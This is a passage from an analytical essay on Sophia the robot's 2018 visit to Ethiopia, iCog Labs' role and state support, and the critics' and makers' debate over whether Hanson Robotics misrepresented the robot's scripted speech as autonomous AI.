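Little of what the robot said has survived. Almost Emerging quotes, in English, two sentences it said to Abiy: "I'm a robot who loves Ethiopia. Your friends taught me a little Amharic." A Ghanaian news report, MyJoyOnline's *Sophia the robot meets Ethiopian PM*, noted that the subject of the conversation was not yet known.

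Delivering a greeting in another language is much easier than conversing in it. For a greeting, somebody has to write the line, produce the sound and match the mouth movements to it. An English synthesiser would mispronounce the Amharic consonants that English lacks, but a recording would be enough. A conversation also requires software that turns Amharic speech into text, and either rules written for Amharic or translation in each direction. None of the reports explains which of these iCog's programmers did.

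No source found so far states which control mode was running when Sophia met Abiy. The robot could have delivered the Amharic lines from a script and then switched to the chatbot for English. Hanson Robotics says on its website that Sophia uses a similar mixture for prepared speeches, combining scripted dialogue with AI while a technician moderates. The Amharic at least was probably scripted, since the occasion was formal, the robot claimed only "a little" of the language, and its usual speech recogniser struggled with some accents even in English.

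### What the hosts wanted

iCog Labs wanted official backing, and it had heard promises before. In February 2015, when Getahun was still deputy minister, he received Goertzel, Getnet's other foreign guests and an OpenCog programmer or two at the ministry. The visitors asked for tax-free zones where start-ups could import equipment. Tsegay reports that Getahun assured them that commitment, space and financial aid would not be an issue, and adds that talking is one thing and walking another. The next day a university department moved the group's seminar at the last minute to a small, foul-smelling room and gave each speaker seven minutes. Nine months later the lab still had no state support.

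Weeks before Sophia arrived, Getnet was still complaining about the government. He told Quartz Africa that it preferred to encourage manufacturing and that officials "think that advanced technologies are a luxury". Some of his relatives and other Ethiopians also questioned why a country where many people lacked food, clean water and health care should spend effort on AI. A famous robot with Ethiopian software was a good answer to people who thought such work impossible in Ethiopia, but not to those who thought it the wrong priority.

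He also hoped to influence young people. He told Xinhua that children who saw Sophia had started thinking that "we are not locked in Ethiopia". This aim gave him a reason to make the lab's contribution sound as large as possible, because an artificial brain would inspire more children than a face tracker would.

Abiy, who had been prime minister for about three months, told the press that Ethiopia should get the most out of the technology and "prepare to deal with its downsides". He didn't specify the downsides in the remarks the Associated Press quoted. He also urged young people to take up AI and spoke of the country's thousands of "brilliant minds". Fitsum, his chief of staff, announced that Ethiopia would "increase support to nurture an innovation eco-system", but didn't name a sum, programme or date.

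The Mail & Guardian called the visit a public relations coup for Abiy because it presented him as young, modern and open to reform. It compared him with the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, whose government had won similar headlines by giving Sophia citizenship. This reading is persuasive, since a photograph with the robot took the prime minister little effort and was seen around the world. But Abiy may also have had a real interest in technology, and Getnet attached some importance to his background in computing.

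Hanson Robotics gained publicity as well. Posts under Sophia's name on Twitter, presumably written or approved by Hanson's staff, thanked Abiy, called Ethiopia a very special country and praised its "world class talent", including the team at iCog Labs. The posts quoted in the press did not mention what the lab had built.

### State support after the visit

Little changed for the lab in the short term. That September, Getnet told Africanews that he saw more opportunity under Abiy than ever before and expected things to change within one to three years, though he still complained about the lack of incentives. He also pointed out that a young programmer in a remote region could not get a loan, because nobody in Ethiopia had a way to value software. He mentioned no grant or contract from the meeting.

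The state later built up its own AI bodies. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024), a survey of AI activity across the continent, describes a centre of excellence in AI and robotics that the science ministry planned at Addis Ababa Science and Technology University, to bring universities and industry together. It also describes the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute. In November 2023 the innovation ministry confirmed that African communications ministers, meeting in Addis Ababa under the African Union, had accepted the institute as the continent's centre of excellence for AI.

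There is no evidence that Sophia's visit caused any of this. Ethiopia had made computing and communications a priority in a national plan that began in 2010, and it had founded two science and technology universities before the robot existed. Governments in many countries also set up AI institutes in these years. A national institute may not have helped a private company such as iCog Labs.

The institute and iCog did work together on a later robot's visit. In 2024 Hanson Robotics sent another robot, Desta, to Addis Ababa, where the public could see it at the new Science Museum. *Imagine A World Where Ai And Humanity Come Together*, a promotional article from What's Out Addis, names the state institute, iCog and the ride-hailing company RIDE as partners. Desta visited iCog Labs in April and performed with the jazz musician Mulatu Astatke. It could reportedly hold a conversation in Amharic,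 using speech recognition, translation to and from English, and a synthetic voice.

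## Was Sophia presented honestly? The critics and the makers

By the time Sophia visited Ethiopia, its makers and critics agreed on most of the facts about how it worked, but still disagreed about whether the makers had misled the public and how much it mattered if they had.

### What the public heard

In April 2017 David Hanson took Sophia on *The Tonight Show* and told Jimmy Fallon that the robot used AI to see people, understand conversation and form relationships. According to Quartz, Fallon then asked, half whispering, whether this meant that Sophia was "basically alive". "Oh yeah, she is basically alive," Hanson replied. Sophia said the programme was its favourite, told a corny joke, remarked that it was getting laughs and suggested that it should host.

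The phrase was Fallon's, and Hanson may only have been playing along with a comedian. But he had just described the robot's abilities seriously, and viewers had no way of knowing whether he was still serious.

Hanson Robotics made a bolder claim in writing. On its web page *Sophia*, written mostly in the first person as if by the robot, the company attributes emotions to Sophia. It adds that tests using phi, Tononi's proposed measure of consciousness, found that Sophia "may even have a rudimentary form of consciousness".

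Iklé and colleagues, who ran the tests, claimed much less and called their results preliminary. Besides the guided meditation, they ran a test without a robot, in which OpenCog read short articles about insects and then about poisons. Phi jumped when the concept "insecticide" first became important. The researchers noted that there are at least 420 ways to calculate phi. Even a very simple circuit can have a phi above zero under Tononi's theory. Hanson was a co-author, so the company had access to the more cautious account.

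The same web page does include a disclaimer that no AI is nearly as smart as a human, that human-written words are sometimes mixed in with the AI's, and that Sophia is partly a "human-crafted science fiction character". Readers can't tell from it which of Sophia's words people wrote. On its questions-and-answers page, however, Hanson Robotics says that Sophia knows which facial expression to use "without being programmed". This is hard to reconcile with Riccio's account, which describes how writers for earlier Hanson robots put tags in the text to trigger a nod or a yawn. Sophia's developers built on that method.

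Some reports of the Ethiopian visit made equally strong claims. The Ghanaian news site Adom Online wrote that Sophia "isn't pre-programmed with answers" and responded by reading people's expressions. Africanews called Sophia the world's most advanced android and wrote that it could hold unscripted conversations. Fitsum, the prime minister's chief of staff, called it "the first humanoid robot", although Hanson had put his Einstein head on a walking humanoid thirteen years earlier.

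At least some of what Sophia said in Addis Ababa was scripted. At the National Museum, in front of dignitaries and the press, the robot spoke to the skeleton of Lucy, a human ancestor who lived 3.2 million years ago. In the speech, which Riccio quotes, Sophia asked Lucy what her friends had been like and whether she had used language. Audrey Brown wrote the lines, and the meeting was Riccio's idea.

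### The case against the makers

The best-known critic was Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. On 4 January 2018 he responded on Twitter to a video interview with Sophia, writing that the robot was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic", according to Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*. He suggested calling it "Potemkin AI", after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great, and told the site that had published the interview, "you are complicit in this scam".

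A tweet under Sophia's name answered the charge of pretence by saying that the robot was "a bit hurt" and did not pretend to be what it was not. The Verge's *Facebook's head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* pointed out that a person had written the tweet. It was a poor answer, because it denied the pretence while being written as if the robot were speaking. One Twitter user asked whether the robot or somebody at the company wrote its tweets and, when challenged, said they really did not know.

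LeCun answered on Facebook on 17 January. In the post, which The Daily Dot quoted, he called Sophia an animatronic puppet with "no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says". He objected mainly that many people were being deceived into thinking otherwise.

Riccio's article supports him, at least on opinions. In spring 2018 Sophia told senior NATO officers that AI was a great opportunity for the alliance. A freelance writer for Hanson Robotics had written the speech, so the officers were hearing a technology company's view of its own industry from what looked like an independent speaker.

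This is close to the main concern of Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher then at the University of Bath. *Putting Sophia or Diella on stage, ethically* (Bryson, 2018) contains her letters to a conference that had announced Sophia as a speaker. She called the idea that a robot was giving a keynote a "fraud" because it hid the people responsible for the words.

She had already attacked the Saudi citizenship. In November 2017, in The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI*, she called it "obviously bullshit" and asked how it would affect people to think that "you can have a citizen that you can buy". A company owns Sophia and can alter it, copy it or switch it off. According to Riccio, four or five Sophias were touring at once before the pandemic. If the citizenship had carried real rights, the owner could have multiplied them by building more robots. Goertzel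 came close to conceding this when he imagined someone printing robots with voting rights to swing an election.

Sophia's Saudi citizenship probably carried no rights. Riccio writes that the Saudis never defined it and that it had no legal status, and Bryson says it was only honorary. She feared it would harm people's idea of citizenship. In Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018), the law professor Ryan Calo accepted Roland Benedikter's similar argument that pretending a puppet is a citizen is dangerous because even symbolic rights for robots weaken the special standing of human rights.

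Goertzel replied in The Verge that Saudi Arabia had been extending human rights at about the time it gave Sophia citizenship, for example by deciding to let women drive. The timing does not show that the robot helped anyone. A year later he told The Next Web (*When you wish upon an algorithm*, 2018) that the citizenship had not been his decision, though by then he was discussing citizenship for AI with the government of Malta. Riccio reports that the women who wrote for Sophia wanted the company to give the Saudi citizenship back. The company kept it and added lines about women's rights to the chatbot.

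Other critics were more worried about what people would believe about AI. Sharma and Cianciolo (2017), in *We're All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot*, argued that robots should not pretend to be human, and that giving AI a human platform creates a false sense of what the technology can do. Sharkey (2018), in *Mama Mia It's Sophia*, thought the risk was greatest when government ministers were in the audience. AI was starting to influence decisions on loans, job applications and prison sentences, and he wanted the people who would regulate it to know what it could really do.

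### The makers' defence

Goertzel agreed with LeCun more than their quarrel suggests. He told Business Insider that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence, and his published explanations of the software support him. In *Sophia is not AGI*, an AI Podcast interview with Lex Fridman during the Covid pandemic, he said that he had pushed Hanson Robotics to be more open about how the robot worked. He also said that if he had not known Hanson, Sophia would probably have annoyed him too, because researchers trying to raise money for AGI would find that people thought it already existed.

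Hanson defended Sophia on artistic grounds. Riccio quotes him as saying in March 2018 that if they made Sophia "only about the reality of robots today", it could not deliver the truth, because "through fiction comes greater truth". In the same article, Riccio asks whether the robot is an elaborate deception and whether he himself is complicit. He answers that Sophia is a work of art and that judging it as state-of-the-art AI misses the point.

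This is a good defence of a theatre performance. Nobody accuses an actor of lying, because the audience knows that somebody wrote the play. Riccio himself says that robots, like actors, depend on the "willing suspension of disbelief", but people can only suspend disbelief willingly if they know they are watching fiction. People at a United Nations meeting or a government technology expo have little reason to think they are. The company also wanted Sophia to count as a research platform, so people are entitled to judge Sophia by what it can do.

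Riccio, a theatre professor, also wrote Sophia's public answer to its critics. At CogX, a London conference, in June 2018, the robot described itself as a prototype and each public appearance as an experiment, and asked what made an emotion true or false. LeCun had called the robot a puppet, and the company's internal title for the script was "Sophia responds to Yann LeCun".

### Explaining the robot online and on stage

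In his June 2018 post, Goertzel asked whether posting clear information online was enough or whether Sophia's makers had a duty to correct misconceptions more actively. He left the question open and called such matters peripheral. On the podcast, he said the makers should be transparent and had been, since he had published an article describing the three control modes.

That article appeared in the autumn of 2017, after the Saudi announcement and about six months after Hanson told Fallon on *The Tonight Show* that Sophia was basically alive. Reporters covering the Ethiopian visit could have read it and the update Goertzel posted less than three weeks before the robot arrived, but some still got basic facts wrong. An article in an online futurist magazine was unlikely to reach as many people as the robot did.

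Goertzel also argued that telling people more would make little difference. He recalled Hanson saying, "You can tell people exactly how it's working and they won't care," and said Hanson was completely right. His example was a test in Austin, Texas, with the robot modelled on Philip K. Dick. Goertzel's friend Stefan Bugaj controlled the robot's side of the conversation from another room, and the team did not tell the participants. The participants met Bugaj afterwards, but some insisted that Dick's spirit had been guiding him as he typed.

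People do seem to keep responding to the robot after they have seen how it works. Giulio Di Sturco, who photographed the exposed back of Sophia's head, told National Geographic that he felt "kind of a connection" when it looked at him and smiled. But feeling a connection is different from believing something false about what machines can do. Even in Goertzel's story, the participants accepted that Bugaj might have been typing, which is what a minister would need to know to judge the state of AI, whatever he felt about the robot.

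Goertzel also admitted on the podcast that he could not always tell which control mode was running from three or four minutes of conversation, though he could in half an hour. This weakens his case, because a television interview may last only a few minutes. If the chief scientist could not always tell in that time, viewers could not be expected to know unless somebody told them.

Bryson's letters show how organisers can present Sophia honestly. The World AI Show invited her to its November 2018 conference in Mauritius, and its organisers appealed to the event's importance for Africa. She answered that she did not see how it would help African farmers for her to join "a charade that deceives them about who actually controls technology". She would come only if the organisers made clear who had written the robot's keynote and put one of its programmers on the panel to answer questions. She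 was unable to travel, but later heard that the organisers had told the audience the speech was completely scripted. She eventually appeared with Sophia at a banking event that was equally open about its script.

The same approach would have worked in Addis Ababa less than five months earlier. iCog Labs's programmers were in the city and the hosts wanted to celebrate them, so having one stand beside the robot and explain the software would have served everybody. On *The Tonight Show*, Hanson could have said in one sentence that people wrote the jokes and the software chose when to tell them.

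### Whether choosing a written reply is AI

Goertzel objected that LeCun was treating Facebook's narrow AI as real and Sophia's as fake, though neither had human-level intelligence. He was right to call Sophia's software AI. Programs that match a sentence to a stored reply have counted as AI since the 1960s, and The Verge noted that Sophia also used face tracking, emotion recognition and movements generated by neural networks.

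He told The Verge that the way Sophia combined perception, action and dialogue was "absolutely cutting-edge". Outside experts who had looked at the public code told Quartz that Sophia was probably best described as a chatbot with a face. Andrew Spielberg, a doctoral student at MIT, thought that Sophia's main contribution was getting many humanlike parts to work together, although others had done each part better. His judgement is probably the fairer one, since he had nothing to gain from it.

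Goertzel later compared Sophia's chatbot with one of Facebook's by letting the two talk to each other for several weeks. Facebook's chatbot, a neural network, produced more varied and fluent sentences but rambled, while Sophia's was more repetitive but could stay on topic for much longer. He thought neither understood what was going on. He gave no figures, but the result is plausible for systems of that period, and it supports his claim that the difference between the companies was smaller than LeCun implied.

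None of this answers the complaint about deception. Facebook's software for recognising faces in photographs was also narrow AI, but the company did not claim on television that it was alive. Goertzel also replied that Facebook had used machine learning to manipulate voters. Business Insider noted that this was an exaggeration, and even if true, it would not have made Sophia's presentation more honest.

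During the Fallon interview, software probably chose Sophia's lines, but a writer supplied the wit. Even "I'm getting laughs" was probably prepared to follow a joke rather than prompted by the audience, since OpenCog's maintainers listed laughter among the sounds they still wanted to detect. The speech to Lucy involved even less AI, because the program did not have to choose what to say.

### Makers, agents and reporters

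LeCun blamed the press as well as the company, with some reason. Business Insider's article about his criticism opened with Sophia's threats to destroy humanity and the marriage proposals the robot had rejected, and ended by promoting the site's latest interview with it.

But the makers had written such lines for journalists to repeat. According to Riccio, Audrey Brown wrote "Okay, I want to destroy humans" and similar remarks in the early days to attract media attention, and they did. The attention brought bookings, and he puts Sophia's fees at $30,000 to $50,000 for an appearance of one to three days and $200,000 to $350,000 for a commercial. Goertzel told The Verge that the value of publicity to a start-up was obvious.

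The philosophers Jaana Parviainen and Mark Coeckelbergh later built a wider argument on this commercial side. Tampere University's *AI politics behind the Sophia robot's media performance* summarises their view that the world tour was a "political choreography" that helped to create a market for social robots and served particular political interests. The fees and the photographs with heads of government fit this reading. It could be right even if everyone at Hanson Robotics was sincere, and Goertzel insisted that Hanson never spoke just for the sake of marketing.

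Booking agents also exaggerated. The London Speaker Bureau advertised Sophia as having "superhuman intelligence", which Hanson Robotics contradicts on its website. The agency was responsible for its wording, but Hanson Robotics earns money from bookings and can reasonably be expected to check how its agents describe the robot.

The blame for the Ethiopian coverage is harder to assign. Neither Adom Online nor Africanews gave a source for its claims about unscripted conversation. The reporters may have taken them from company publicity or older articles. They should have checked, since a short search would have led them to Quartz's explanation from the previous November. But Hanson's staff were in Addis Ababa with the robot and knew that it was reciting Brown's lines, and none of the reports quotes them as saying so.

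### Inspiration as an excuse

One of Goertzel's defences was that a false impression could do some good. He told The Verge that for most of his career people had thought human-level AI was hopeless, but that half the public now thought it had arrived. He expected it within five to ten years, so he considered the new mistake smaller than the old one. On the podcast he said, "we are fooling people 100% toward a good end." He was referring to robots that comfort the sick, which he contrasted with a humanlike salesman built to cheat people.

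Even a correct forecast about AGI does not make a claim about a particular robot in 2017 any truer. Under this argument, the people doing the fooling also get to decide which ends are good. A lonely patient who benefits from a kind face is a sympathetic case, but Hanson Robotics was earning most of its publicity and fees from conferences and advertisements.

In Ethiopia, Getnet wanted the robot to inspire young people, and many children were no doubt excited. But the truth about how it worked would have inspired them at least as well. Riccio estimates that small Ethiopian companies did about 25 per cent of Sophia's coding. He was an insider but not a programmer, and he gives no source, but even a much smaller share would have been something to be proud of. A student who learned that people had to write the robot's face-tracking code, rules and dialogue would have had a better idea of what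 to study than one who believed that it thought for itself.

Sharkey's fear about policymakers also applies to Sophia's visit to Ethiopia, where it met Prime Minister Abiy, whose chief of staff misdescribed the robot. There is no evidence that any Ethiopian policy rested on a mistaken idea of Sophia, and Abiy, who has a degree in computer science, may have understood it better than most of its hosts. The deception, if that is the right word, was unnecessary, though it probably did little measurable harm there.

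### The argument since language models

Language models have weakened LeCun's comparison of Sophia to a puppet. Since Hanson's team connected Sophia to models such as GPT-4, it has been able to give unscripted answers to questions that no writer foresaw. Researchers still argue about whether such models understand what they produce, but the claim of "zero understanding" is much harder to defend for them than for a list of stored replies. Bryson expected something like this in 2018, when she wrote that critics were relying too much on the idea of a puppet, which would become "a worse and worse metaphor" as AI improved.

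As Sophia's conversation has improved, it has become harder to tell how the robot is working on a given day. When Edwards asked Sophia how it learned things and it replied with a question about Bitcoin, he could tell something had gone wrong. Language models seldom fail so obviously. In 2024 Sophia still had a mode for prepared performances, and an operator could take over at any time. At the Hong Kong concert in 2026, listeners could not have told from the songs alone whether a person or a model had written them. Audiences may also credit Hanson Robotics for fluency that comes from OpenAI's or Meta's language models.

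Bryson's own objection never depended on how well the machine talked, and in late 2025 she applied it to Diella, an AI system that Albania had given the title of minister. An anti-corruption conference had invited her to share a panel with it. She told the organisers that she would ask who had built the "minister", who was responsible for its actions and how its decisions were recorded. She added that Sophia's hosts had at least admitted to their scripts, but as far as she knew, nobody had said who was programming Diella or whose interests it represented. On 9 December the organisers replied that Diella would not be on the panel because they had decided to have speakers in person.

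These questions are harder to answer when Sophia uses a language model than they were when it visited Addis Ababa in 2018. Hanson Robotics could have named the person who wrote the speech to Lucy. For an unscripted answer today, it would have to explain which company's model produced the words, what instructions its own staff had given the model, and whether an operator had stepped in.
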